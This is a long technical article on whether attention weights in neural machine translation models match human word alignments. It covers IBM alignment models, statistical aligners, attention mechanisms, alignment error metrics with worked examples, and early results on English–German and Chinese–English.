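# Do attention weights in neural translation models correspond to word alignments?

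## Word alignments, attention weights and why they were equated

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to translate sentences from one language into another. From 2014 on, many such networks contained an attention component. For each word of the translation, this component gives every word of the source sentence a non-negative number, called an attention weight, and these weights add up to one. Drawn as a grid, with larger weights brighter, they look much like a word alignment, which is a set of links between the words of a source sentence and the words that translate them. Researchers soon read the weights as word alignments, and people who rely on the grids will be misled if that reading is wrong. If it is right, a translation model also provides a rough bilingual dictionary, and anyone can trace a mistranslated word back to the source word behind it.

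Word alignments predate attention weights by about twenty years. They come from statistical machine translation, in which programs estimated translation probabilities from large collections of translated text. Neural networks later replaced this approach.

### Alignment as a hidden variable

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM, 1993) describes an alignment as a set of lines between the words of two sentences. Its first example pairs *And the program has been implemented* with *Le programme a été mis en application*. Lines run from *the* to *Le*, from *program* to *programme*, from *has* to *a* and from *been* to *été*. *Implemented* has three lines, to *mis*, *en* and *application*, and *And* has none. In *Les pauvres sont démunis* (*The poor don't have any money*), the last four English words jointly produce *sont démunis*, and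 no finer pairing makes much sense. In *J'applaudis à la décision* (*I applaud the decision*), nothing in the English corresponds to *à*, so the paper links it to an "empty" word at position zero.

People do not always agree on which words correspond. In *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, Och and Ney (2003) call word correspondence subjective and say it is most problematic for idioms, free translations and missing function words.

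Nor does translated text come with links already marked. The IBM group had the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament in French and English, sentence matched with sentence, and nothing below that level. They therefore treated the alignment as a latent variable, something that the model assumes to exist but that nobody observes. The probability of a French sentence f given an English sentence e is then a sum over every alignment a that could connect them:

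Pr(f | e) = Σₐ Pr(f, a | e)

The sum has a very large number of terms. If each French word has exactly one link, either to one of l English words or to the empty word, a French sentence of m words has (l + 1)ᵐ possible alignments, or about 26 billion when both sentences have ten words.

IBM Model 1, the simplest of the five models that Brown and colleagues proposed, makes the sum manageable by assuming that all these alignments are equally likely beforehand. All that remains to learn is a table of translation probabilities t(f | e), the chance that the English word e comes out as the French word f. Because each French word gets its link independently of the others, the sum over billions of alignments turns into a product of short sums, one for each French word:

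Pr(f | e) = constant × Πⱼ Σᵢ t(fⱼ | eᵢ)

Given both sentences, the probability that the French word fⱼ links to the English word eᵢ is t(fⱼ | eᵢ) divided by the sum of t(fⱼ | eₖ) over all English positions k. So Model 1 too gives each French word a row of non-negative numbers, one per English position, that add up to one. The meaning of these numbers is clear from the model's construction, since each French word depends on the identity of just one English word, the one it links to.

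Estimating the table requires links to count, and finding the links requires the table. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts from a guess and repeats the two steps in turn. In *A Statistical MT Tutorial Workbook*, Knight (1999) works through an example with a corpus of two sentence pairs, written in letters that can stand for *blue house* / *maison bleue* and *blue* / *bleue*. Knight drops the empty word and requires every English word to produce exactly one French word.

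Every translation probability starts at 1/2. The longer pair has two possible alignments, a parallel one (*blue* with *maison*, *house* with *bleue*) and a crossing one (*blue* with *bleue*, *house* with *maison*). Each has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and dividing by their total gives each a weight of 1/2. The shorter pair has only one alignment, which gets a weight of 1. Each link's count is the sum of the weights of the alignments that contain it, so *blue*–*maison* gets 1/2, *blue*–*bleue* gets 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, and the two links from *house* get 1/2 each. Dividing each count by the total for its English word gives new probabilities of 1/4 for *blue*–*maison* and 3/4 for *blue*–*bleue*, while both probabilities for *house* stay at 1/2. In the second round, the crossing alignment has probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 and the parallel one has 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the probabilities for *house* change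 too.

| Translation probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *blue* as *maison* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.0001 |
| *blue* as *bleue* | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.9999 |
| *house* as *maison* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.9999 |
| *house* as *bleue* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0001 |

*House* never occurs without *blue* in this corpus, and it occurs with *bleue* as often as with *maison*. The procedure still separates the two French words, because the second pair links *bleue* to *blue* and so makes the crossing alignment of the first pair more probable. Brown and colleagues proved that the likelihood under Model 1 has a single maximum, so any starting guess without zeros leads to the same answer. But EM raises the probability of the French sentences given the English ones, and Och and Ney point out that a higher probability need not mean better links. The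 links therefore have to be checked against alignments made by people.

### The statistical aligners

Model 1 ignores word order, so the first French word is as likely to link to the last English word as to the first. Model 2 adds probabilities for positions. Models 3 to 5 add fertility, the number of words a given word produces, which lets them learn that German *übermorgen* becomes four words in English (*the day after tomorrow*). A hidden Markov model, which other researchers added later, makes each link depend on the one before it, because neighbouring words tend to stay neighbours in translation.

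The standard program for fitting these models was Och's *GIZA++*, an extension of software from a 1999 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. Och and Ney trained the models in succession on the same text, starting each one from the final parameters of the simpler model before it. On 34,000 German–English sentence pairs from dialogues about appointments and travel, the alignment error rate (which measures disagreement with human links, with 0 being perfect) fell from 17.0 percent with Model 1 to 6.5 percent with Model 4.

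*A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2* (Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith, 2013) introduced fast_align, which returned to a simpler model by replacing Model 2's large table of position probabilities with a preference for the diagonal of the grid. Apart from a fixed share for the empty word, the probability of linking target position i (of m) to source position j (of n) is proportional to exp(−λ |i/m − j/n|). A single parameter, λ, sets how fast the probability falls away from the diagonal, and setting it to 0 gives Model 1. On a French–English corpus of 117 million words, training took 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with 17.2 for Model 4.

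fast_align matched human links much less closely than Model 4 did on French–English, and slightly more closely on Chinese–English. The other test was translation quality, usually measured by BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, based this score on the sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Higher is better. On a scale of 0 to 100, translation systems built on fast_align's links beat those built on Model 4's by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all three language pairs that Dyer and colleagues tried, so an alignment closer to the human one was evidently not always more useful for translation.

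In all of these models, each word on one side may link to only one word on the other, although the German compound *Zahnarzttermin* should link to both words of *dentist's appointment*. The usual remedy is to train the aligner twice, once in each direction, and merge the results. The intersection, which keeps only the links found in both runs, gives a sparse one-to-one alignment with few false links. The union keeps every link found in either run, so it misses fewer correct links but includes more false ones. Och and Ney also tried a compromise that starts with the intersection and adds some links from the union.

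A widely used rule of this kind, grow-diag-final, appears in lecture notes from Heidelberg University (2015). It starts with the intersection and examines the eight cells around each link in the grid. It adds a link from the union if the link is in one of those cells and at least one of its two words is still unlinked. This repeats until nothing changes. A last pass adds links from the union, adjacent or not, wherever one of the two words is still unlinked.

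Statistical translation systems depended on word alignments, which they produced in a separate step before translation. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes how the open-source system Moses first aligns the words of a large parallel corpus, then collects the target phrases that each source phrase maps to, and turns the counts into a table of phrase translations. In the table that Li excerpts, German *europa* corresponds to *europe* with probability 0.887 and to *european* with probability 0.054.

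### One output step of a model with attention

The first neural translation models had no alignments. An encoder network read the source sentence and compressed it into a single fixed-length vector, from which a decoder network wrote the translation. Quality dropped quickly as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed-length vector was the bottleneck. They kept one vector per source word and had the decoder form a new mixture of these vectors for each word it wrote.

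Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, which read the source sentence one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next. One runs from left to right, the other from right to left. The encoder state hⱼ joins the vectors they produce at source position j. It therefore contains information about the whole sentence, with the emphasis on the words around position j, rather than about the j-th word alone.

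Suppose now that the decoder has written i − 1 words and is in state sᵢ₋₁. To produce word i, a small network a first gives every source position a score:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ) = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector v. The score is meant to express how well the input around position j matches the output at position i. A softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

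αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

If the three words of a source sentence have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Attention has no equivalent of the empty word, because the weights must add up to one across the source words even for an output word that corresponds to nothing in the source.

The weights go into an average of the encoder states, the context vector:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

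The decoder next computes its new state sᵢ from its old state, the previous output word yᵢ₋₁ and the context vector. A final layer takes the previous word, the new state and the context vector and assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, which had 30,000 words in these experiments. The prediction therefore depends both on the source sentence, through the context vector, and on the words the model has already output.

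Model 1 and attention both average over source positions. Model 1 makes a separate prediction for each possible link, using one English word, and averages the predictions, whereas attention averages the encoder states and makes one prediction from the result. Bahdanau and colleagues state that the alignment in their model is not a latent variable. Their whole calculation is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model, without EM. The training objective is the probability of the correct translation and contains no term for the attention weights.

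A year later, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, changed the order of the steps. The 2014 model computes the weights from the decoder's previous state, uses them to form the context vector, and then uses the context vector to help compute the new state. Luong and colleagues' model updates the decoder state first and computes the weights from this current state. It then combines the state and the context vector into another vector, which it uses to predict the word. They also tried simpler scoring functions, including a dot product between the decoder state and the encoder state. In both designs, the model computes the weights for each output word before it chooses that word.

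### The weights read as an alignment

Attention weights came to be equated with word alignments partly because of the terminology. Bahdanau and colleagues named the scoring network an "alignment model" and put "align" in their title. Li counts three occurrences of "attention" in their paper and more than twenty of "alignment". Bahdanau and colleagues also interpreted each weight αᵢⱼ as the probability that the target word yᵢ is aligned to, or translated from, the source word xⱼ. Under this interpretation, the context vector is the expected encoder state over possible alignments. Luong and colleagues kept the terminology, writing of an "alignment vector" and describing word alignments as a by-product of attention.

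Bahdanau and colleagues also printed four heatmaps of attention weights, with the English source along one axis and the French output along the other. Each cell's shade showed a weight, from black for 0 to white for 1. They chose one sentence freely and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Researchers had long drawn word alignments on the same kind of grid, with a filled square for each link, so anyone in the field knew how to read the heatmaps. Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with broadly similar word order.

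The more striking cells are off the diagonal. English *European Economic Area* becomes *zone économique européenne*, with the order reversed. In the heatmap, the weight for *zone* falls on *Area*, and the weights for the next two French words fall on *Economic* and then *European*. The model learned this from sentence pairs alone, as GIZA++ does, without rules about French adjectives or any marked links. For this phrase, its weights matched the links a bilingual reader would draw.

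In Bahdanau and colleagues' other example, the model translates *the man* as *l'homme*. A conventional alignment links *the* to *l'* and *man* to *homme*. But the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* depends on the noun as well as on *the*. In the heatmap, the row for *l'* has weight on both *the* and *man*, and Bahdanau and colleagues credit this for the correct article. They present it as an advantage of soft alignment over hard alignment. In Brown and colleagues' terms, however, *l'* does not translate *man*, even though the choice of *l'* depends on it. So Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced the alignment reading, already credited attention with drawing on source words outside the alignment.

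The model's better translations made it more attractive to interpret attention weights as alignments. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU on English–French, against 17.82 for the same kind of network without it, and its quality held up on sentences of 50 words or more. Longer training raised its score to 28.45. Moses still scored higher on the full test set, at 33.30, but on sentences without unknown words the neural model scored slightly higher, 36.15 to 35.63.

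The weights were also used to fill in unknown words. Neural models of the time output a placeholder for any word outside their vocabulary, which could then be replaced with the source word that received the most attention or with a dictionary translation of that word. Luong and colleagues gained 1.9 BLEU points on English–German this way, which they took as a sign that their models had learned useful alignments for unknown words.

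Gains in BLEU are evidence that attention helps translation, but only indirect evidence about where the weights fall. The only direct evidence in the 2014 paper was four example sentences and its authors' judgement of them. Luong and colleagues noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet assessed the learned alignments as a whole.

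## How attention is turned into links and scored

To assess attention over a whole test set, researchers take sentence pairs in which people have marked the word links, collect a model's attention weights for the same pairs, and score how well the two agree. The choices made at each step can make the same weights look good or poor.

The German sentence *wir haben es gesehen* means *we saw it*. Word for word it is "we have it seen", because German forms this past tense with the auxiliary *haben* and puts the participle *gesehen* last. Suppose annotators are sure that *we* goes with *wir*, *saw* with *gesehen* and *it* with *es*, and that they allow but do not require a link between *saw* and *haben*. Suppose a model produces the weights below, where bold marks the sure links and italics the possible one.

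| | wir | haben | es | gesehen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| saw | 0.05 | *0.45* | 0.10 | **0.40** |
| it | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.20 |

### Forced decoding or the model's own output

Annotators mark links for one translation of each sentence. A widely used set from RWTH Aachen University covers 508 German–English sentence pairs, and *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still trained and tested an aligner on German–English data of this kind. A model that generates its own translation of the German will seldom produce exactly the English the annotators saw, so its words will usually have no human links.

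Forced decoding avoids the problem by feeding the decoder the reference translation one word at a time, whatever the model would have written itself. If the reference starts with *we* and the model would have chosen *I*, the decoder still receives *we* at the second step. At each step, the model computes its attention weights as usual from the source sentence and the reference words so far, and a program records them. Luong and colleagues scored their models this way in 2015.

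The model may give some words in the reference translation a low probability, and the attention weights at those steps may be noisy. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore also tested free decoding, in which the model writes its own translation. They considered hand-made links for that output the best test but too expensive, so they ran an automatic aligner in both directions and counted the links found in both runs as sure and the rest as possible. The attention is therefore scored against automatic links that contain errors of their own.

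A model's own output also tends to be easier to align because, as Ding and colleagues noticed, it is often more literal than the reference translation. A model might write *we have seen it*, which has one English word for each German word and no doubtful link to *haben*. Attention in their recurrent German–English model had an AER of 42.8 percent under forced decoding and 33.6 percent under free decoding, though the two figures were calculated against different reference links. The weights were only slightly more spread out under forced decoding, so the forcing itself seems to add little noise.

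At each step the decoder reads one target word and predicts the next, so a row of weights could belong to either word. Most studies assign the row to the predicted word, but Luong and colleagues assigned it to the word just read whenever their scoring function compared decoder and encoder states. In the example, that would assign the row for *saw* to *we* and the row for *it* to *saw*, producing two wrong links, *we*–*haben* and *saw*–*es*. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) compares the two assignments for the Transformer, the architecture that replaced recurrent translation models. Three kinds of error, such as function words linked to the tokens that end the sentence, made up 60.6 percent of all errors under one assignment and 38.7 percent under the other.

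### From weights to links

The usual rule links each target word to the source word with the highest attention weight. Here it gives *we*–*wir*, *saw*–*haben* and *it*–*es*. For *saw*, the weight is 0.45 on *haben* and 0.40 on *gesehen*, so the rule picks the possible link *saw*–*haben* and misses the sure link *saw*–*gesehen*.

Since attention has no empty word, this rule links every target word to some source word. *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives the *of* after *is fond* as an example of a word that may have no counterpart in the source. If the reference were *we saw it all*, the row for *all* would also have a highest weight, which would add a false link.

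Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, kept each word's highest-weight link only if the weight was above 0.2. This rule changes nothing in the example, because the largest of four weights that add up to one is at least 0.25. In a long sentence, it removes links for words whose attention is widely spread. Mi and colleagues observed that more links pass the threshold when attention is more concentrated.

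Another option is to keep every cell above a threshold, so that a target word can have several links or none. With a threshold of 0.2, the example yields exactly the four links the annotators marked. Lowering it to 0.15 adds a false link from *it* to *gesehen*, and raising it to 0.5 leaves *saw* with no link. Yang and colleagues apply this kind of rule to similarities between word vectors, keeping a pair if its normalised similarity exceeds 0.001 in both directions. The suitable threshold can therefore differ between systems.

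Subwords also complicate the conversion, because many translation models split rarer words into pieces, while people and statistical aligners link whole words. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, added up the weights of a source word's pieces and averaged the weights across a target word's pieces. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, linked each target piece to the source piece with the highest weight, then linked two words if any of their pieces were linked.

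These rules can disagree. If a model split *haben* into two pieces with weights of 0.225 each (unlikely for such a common word), *haben* would still have 0.45 under the first rule, and *saw* would link to it. Under the second rule, *saw* would link to *gesehen*, which has the highest weight of any single piece, at 0.40. The second rule also lets one target word link to several source words. In an example from Zenkel and colleagues, *cherry-pick* has six pieces and could link to as many as six source words. Ding and colleagues found a wide gap between a recurrent model's attention and GIZA++, and suspected that subwords were largely responsible because an earlier study that used whole words had found a much narrower gap.

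Some studies train a second model in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, as with statistical aligners. Merging lowered the AER of Ding and colleagues' recurrent German–English attention to 36.9 percent, from 42.8 percent in one direction and 47.5 percent in the other. Comparing one model's attention with merged GIZA++ links therefore puts the attention at a disadvantage.

### The alignment error rate

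Och and Ney designed the alignment error rate for reference alignments with two grades of link. Let A be the set of proposed links, S the sure links and P the possible links, where every sure link also counts as possible. Precision is the share of proposed links that are at least possible, |A∩P| / |A|. Recall is the share of sure links that the system found, |A∩S| / |S|. The error rate combines the counts:

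AER = 1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

In the example, A and S have three links each. Two of the proposed links are sure and all three are possible, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and AER is 1 − (2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.167. A false link from *all* in *we saw it all* would raise AER to 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.286.

If the annotators mark only sure links, AER equals 1 minus F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) applies AER to a regional language of Italy using only sure links.

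When the reference has both sure and possible links, AER no longer equals 1 − F1. *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation* (Fraser and Marcu, 2007) gives an example in which each system proposes 100 links and the reference has 100 sure links. One system finds 50 sure links, and its other 50 links are not even possible, so its precision and recall are both 0.50. The other has 75 links that are at least possible, of which 25 are sure, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.25. F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.375, as it should when precision and recall are so unequal, but AER is 0.5 for both. An aligner can therefore lower its AER by proposing only a few safe links. Fraser later described systems tuned for AER that did this and reached an AER of about 5 percent on French–English data. Attention is less open to this problem when each target word is linked to its highest-weight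 source word, because the number of links then always equals the number of target words. The problem can return when links are chosen by a threshold on the weights.

### Scores that use the weights directly

AER discards everything about a row except the links that come out of it. A weight of 0.45 counts as much as one of 0.99. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) introduced a soft version, SAER, which uses the weights themselves. Let W be the grid of weights, and let S and P now be grids with a 1 at each sure or possible link and a 0 everywhere else:

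SAER = 1 − (|W×S| + |W×P|) / (|W| + |S|)

The multiplication is cell by cell, and the bars stand for the sum of all cells. The weights on the sure links add up to 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.90, and the possible link brings the total to 2.35. SAER is therefore 1 − (1.90 + 2.35) / (3 + 3) = 0.292.

Koehn and Knowles used two simpler scores. Both use fast_align's links between the source and the model's own output as the reference. The match score is the share of output words whose highest attention weight falls on the source word fast_align chose. The probability mass score is the average weight on the chosen words. If fast_align returned exactly the three sure links in the example, the match score would be 2/3 and the probability mass score would be 1.90 / 3 = 0.633.

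When an output word has several links, say n, the match counts as correct if the linked words have the n highest weights, and the mass is the sum of their weights. If fast_align also linked *saw* to *haben*, the match score would rise to 1 and the mass to 0.783, even though the attention weights stayed the same. Koehn and Knowles excluded output words without links from both scores, so attention at those words counted as neither right nor wrong.

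Attention loss, from Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It first divides a weight of one equally among the source words linked to a target word. Calling these shares Al and the attention weights At, the loss for target word t is:

loss(t) = −Σᵢ Al(i, t) log At(i, t)

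With only the sure links and natural logarithms, the losses are −log 0.80 = 0.223 for *we*, 0.916 for *saw* and 0.357 for *it*, an average of 0.499. The loss can reach zero only for a word with a single link. If *saw* had two links, the lowest possible loss would be 0.693, from a 50–50 split. Ghader and Monz treated an unaligned target word as linked to every source word, so its loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly.

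They also measured attention entropy, which needs no reference alignment:

entropy(t) = −Σᵢ At(i, t) log At(i, t)

Entropy measures how spread out the weights are, whether or not they fall on the right words. It is 0 when one source word has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal (log 4 = 1.386 for four words). The three rows of the example have entropies of 0.708, 1.106 and 0.871.

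The table below shows how differently the scores respond to small changes in the row for *saw*. The other two rows stay the same, and mass, loss and entropy are averages over the three target words.

| Weights for *saw* (wir, haben, es, gesehen) | AER | SAER | Mass on sure links | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.633 | 0.499 | 0.895 |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.45 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.650 | 0.459 | 0.895 |
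| 0.05, 0.84, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.167 | 0.357 | 0.503 | 1.728 | 0.717 |

Moving 0.05 from *haben* to *gesehen* reduces AER to zero and barely changes the other measures. Moving nearly all of the weight on *gesehen* to *haben* leaves AER unchanged but more than triples the loss, because the negative logarithm grows quickly as a weight approaches zero. Entropy is lowest in the last case, where the attention for *saw* is most concentrated and furthest from the sure link.

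The two scores can also move in opposite directions in real systems, though the disagreement is milder. In *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, one version of a component that tracks which source words have already received attention lowered AER from 54.67 to 54.46 percent but raised SAER from 67.00 to 67.10. Differences this small mean little by themselves, but a claim that one model's attention is closer to the human alignment has to be stated with the score used.

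### What the scores cannot show

Every score that uses a reference depends on the annotators' decisions. Under the highest-weight rule, the example has an AER of 0.167 because *saw*–*haben* is marked as a possible link. With the same attention weights, AER would be 0.143 if the guidelines required that link and 0.333 if they ruled it out.

Guidelines for marking sure and possible links differ considerably in practice. The 484 French–English sentence pairs that Fraser and Marcu used have 4,376 sure links, about 9 per pair, and 19,222 possible ones. When they re-annotated the first 110 pairs under guidelines that allow only sure links, they marked 2,292, or about 21 per pair. In the RWTH German–English set, by contrast, 91 percent of the links are sure. AERs on these different sets are hardly comparable. Ding and colleagues relied on AER throughout, but advised against using word alignment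 to benchmark the kind of interpretation method they were testing, because alignment itself is ambiguous.

The highest-weight rule also limits recall. If *saw*–*haben* were a sure link, there would be four sure links but only three target words, so the rule could find at most three of the links, and the best possible AER would be 0.143. SAER has the same limit because each row of weights adds up to one. The size of the effect depends on the data. Ghader and Monz found an average of 1.1 linked source words per noun and 1.2 per verb on the English side of the RWTH set. If all of those links were sure, recall could reach about 91 percent for nouns and 83 percent for verbs.

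Word order also affects the scores. A rule that ignores the words and links each target word to the source word at the nearest relative position gives *we*–*wir*, *saw*–*es* and *it*–*gesehen* on *wir haben es gesehen*, for an AER of 0.667. On the Swedish *vi såg det*, which has the same word order as *we saw it*, its AER is zero. A low error rate for two languages with similar word order may therefore come largely from a preference for linking words at similar positions, and a position-only baseline is needed to distinguish this from knowledge of which words translate each other.

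Using the soft scores also means assuming that a weight on an encoder state is a weight on the word at that position. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, the source of SAER, gives a closely related warning that the weight cannot be taken as the proportion of that word being translated, because each state also reflects the rest of the sentence. The 0.45 on *haben* could reflect use of the auxiliary or of information about *gesehen* in that encoder state, and none of the scores can distinguish the two.

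A good AER also does not imply good translations. Fraser and Marcu tested this for statistical systems by making GIZA++ alignments of varying quality. They gave the aligner between one sixteenth and eight times the original amount of French–English text, and merged the two alignment directions in three ways. They built a translation system from each alignment, keeping the rest of the training material constant, and measured its BLEU score. The squared correlation between 1 − AER and BLEU was 0.16, so a linear relation with AER explained only 16 percent of the variation in BLEU.

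Part of the trouble was the score itself. Balanced F1 on the 110 pairs with only sure links gave a squared correlation of 0.67. Fraser and Marcu then varied the balance between precision and recall with a parameter α:

F = 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall)

An α below 0.5 gives recall more weight. The best setting for the 110 pairs, 0.4, raised the squared correlation to 0.85, and an α of 0.1 gave 0.93 for Arabic–English. They chose each α to fit the same results, which inflates these figures, and on a French–English corpus eight times as large the best squared correlation was only 0.64. Even so, these correlations are all far above 0.16, and they recommended that researchers stop using AER.

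Fraser and Marcu tested systems that build phrase tables from word links, so missing links directly affect which phrases those systems can learn. A neural model has no phrase table, and Fraser and Marcu called for separate tests in other kinds of translation system. Their result gives no reason to expect that a neural model whose attention has a lower AER will translate better.

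## What the first measurements found, 2015 to 2017

Luong and colleagues published the first alignment scores for a whole test set in 2015. Over the next two years, other groups measured attention on Chinese, Czech, Russian and German. The results ranged from near parity with a statistical aligner to almost no agreement with one.

### English–German

Luong and colleagues trained their models on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. They then used forced decoding on the 508 pairs of the RWTH set, from English into German, and linked each German word to the English word with the highest weight. They compared the results with those of the Berkeley aligner, a statistical program that trains a hidden Markov model in each direction and encourages the two to agree on their links. The aligner's AER was 32 percent, and the attention models' AERs were between 34 and 39 percent.

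That is a good result for weights not trained to produce links, but the comparison was uneven. The Berkeley aligner was trained on about a million sentence pairs, fewer than the translation models had, but these included the 508 test pairs. It could also give a word several links, while the highest-weight rule allowed each German word only one.

The model with 39 percent is the most instructive of the group, because it does not compare the decoder state with the encoder states at all. Luong and colleagues called its scoring function location-based. A matrix W turns the decoder state hₜ directly into one score per source position:

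aₜ = softmax(W hₜ)

For a given decoder state, the seventh source position gets the same score whether the word there is *house* or *however*. The model scores a fixed number of positions, so it ignores words near the end of very long sentences.

The decoder state carries some information about the source. It starts from the encoder's final state, and at each step it also receives the vector used to predict the previous word, which includes the previous context vector. The location-based model therefore has more information than a baseline that links each word to the one at the nearest relative position. Still, it cannot find a source word by matching it, and its AER was only 5 points worse than that of the best single model. A model that mostly tracks its position in the sentence therefore seems able to achieve much of the agreement with human links on this test set.

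The single model with the lowest AER also relied on position. For the t-th output word, it considered only source positions t − 10 to t + 10, on the assumption that the two languages have roughly the same word order, and scored them by comparing states. Another model, which predicted where to centre this window, translated slightly better but had a slightly higher AER.

| Model | AER (%) | BLEU with unknown words left in | BLEU with unknown words replaced |
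|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, all positions | 39 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Dot product, all positions | not reported | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| State comparison, window at the same position | 34 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| State comparison, window at a predicted position | 36 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Eight models combined | 34 | not reported | 23.0 |
| Berkeley aligner | 32 | – | – |

Combining eight models raised BLEU to 23.0, but AER was the same as the best single model's. Luong and colleagues saw this as another example of the weak relation between AER and translation quality that Fraser and Marcu had found.

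The 39 percent was also calculated using a different reading of the grid from the AERs of the other single models, because Luong and colleagues assigned rows to the word just read only for the models that compare states. They did not report the scores with these assignments reversed.

Luong and colleagues printed heatmaps that were less sharp than the four in Bahdanau and colleagues' paper, and thought this might be because German is harder to translate into than French. In one of them, a model that attends to all positions shows bright stripes at *reality* and at the full stop, which means it gave weight to these two when producing many German words that no bilingual reader would link to them. Luong and colleagues fed in the English sentence in reverse order, so the stripes lie at the beginning of the encoder's input.

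### Replacing unknown words

The last two columns of the table come from a test that doesn't require human-annotated alignment links. If attention finds the right source words for a model's unknown-word placeholders, using those words to fill in the placeholders should raise BLEU.

Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, had already used this procedure with the 2014 model. They took the source word with the highest weight and looked it up in a dictionary built with fast_align. If the word began with a capital letter, they copied it, since it was probably a name. This added 3.1 BLEU points on English–French and 2.5 on English–German.

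Luong and colleagues gained 1.2 points with the location-based model and up to 1.9 with the others. On German–English, the same step added 2.1 points to their best model. They concluded that the location-based function does not learn good alignments. The location-based model got less than two thirds of the best model's gain, so it falls further behind on this test than on AER.

The size of a gain also depends on how many placeholders the model produces. When Jean and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary to 500,000 words, the model produced fewer placeholders, and replacing them added only about 0.8 points on English–French and 1.4 on English–German. Luong and colleagues' models all shared a vocabulary but may not have produced the same number of placeholders, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.9 is only a rough measure of alignment quality.

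Unknown words are probably an easy case for attention, too. Luong and colleagues replaced rare words with the same placeholder on both sides of their training data, so a name such as *Kerr*, if it is outside both vocabularies, becomes a placeholder in both the English and the German sentence. A model that compares states then only has to find a placeholder in the source, and many sentences will have just one. The location-based model has no direct way of doing this. A gain in BLEU is therefore good evidence that attention can locate rare words, which is what the procedure needs, but little evidence that it can locate verbs, articles or prepositions.

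### Chinese–English

Agreement was much worse on Chinese–English. In *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) trained the 2014 model on 2.56 million sentence pairs. They scored it as Luong and colleagues did, on 450 sentence pairs in which people had marked the word links. AER was 54.64 percent from Chinese into English and 52.49 percent from English into Chinese. Conventional aligners reach about 30 percent on the same data.

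From Chinese into English, the model beat Moses, a system built on word alignments, on four of five test sets, by 1.0 to 2.5 BLEU points. From English into Chinese, it beat Moses on all five. A model could evidently translate better than Moses even though its highest attention weights disagreed with human alignment links about half the time.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the errors with a sentence about President Bush condemning a suicide bombing. In the English–Chinese model, the weights for *buxi* (*Bush*) are spread over *president*, *bush* and *condemns*, all with fairly low values. The weights for *gongji* (*attack*) are spread over *condemns*, *suicide*, *bombing* and *attack*. The Chinese–English model aligns *condemns* well but misaligns *us* (the country) and *bush*. Because the two models made different mistakes, Cheng and colleagues then trained them together with a penalty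 for disagreement.

Some of these misplaced weights are on words in the same phrase, and they are more common for some words than for others. Cheng and colleagues calculated the average attention entropy for nine English words. It was 2.21 for *to* and *and*, which is about the entropy of attention divided equally among nine source words (with natural logarithms). For the rare words *inspects*, *rebellious* and *noticing*, it was between 0.19 and 0.29, so nearly all the weight was on one source word. This pattern fits the success of attention with rare words in the replacement test, although low entropy does not show that the weight is on the right word.

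*Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* reports almost the same error rate from a separate experiment. Its baseline was also the 2014 model, trained on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, and its AER on 900 sentence pairs aligned by hand was 54.67 percent. That is closer to the 54.64 percent of Cheng and colleagues than one should expect, and the two test sets probably overlap, because both groups took their pairs from the same collection. But one group trained on twice as much data as the other, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation for the high error rate.

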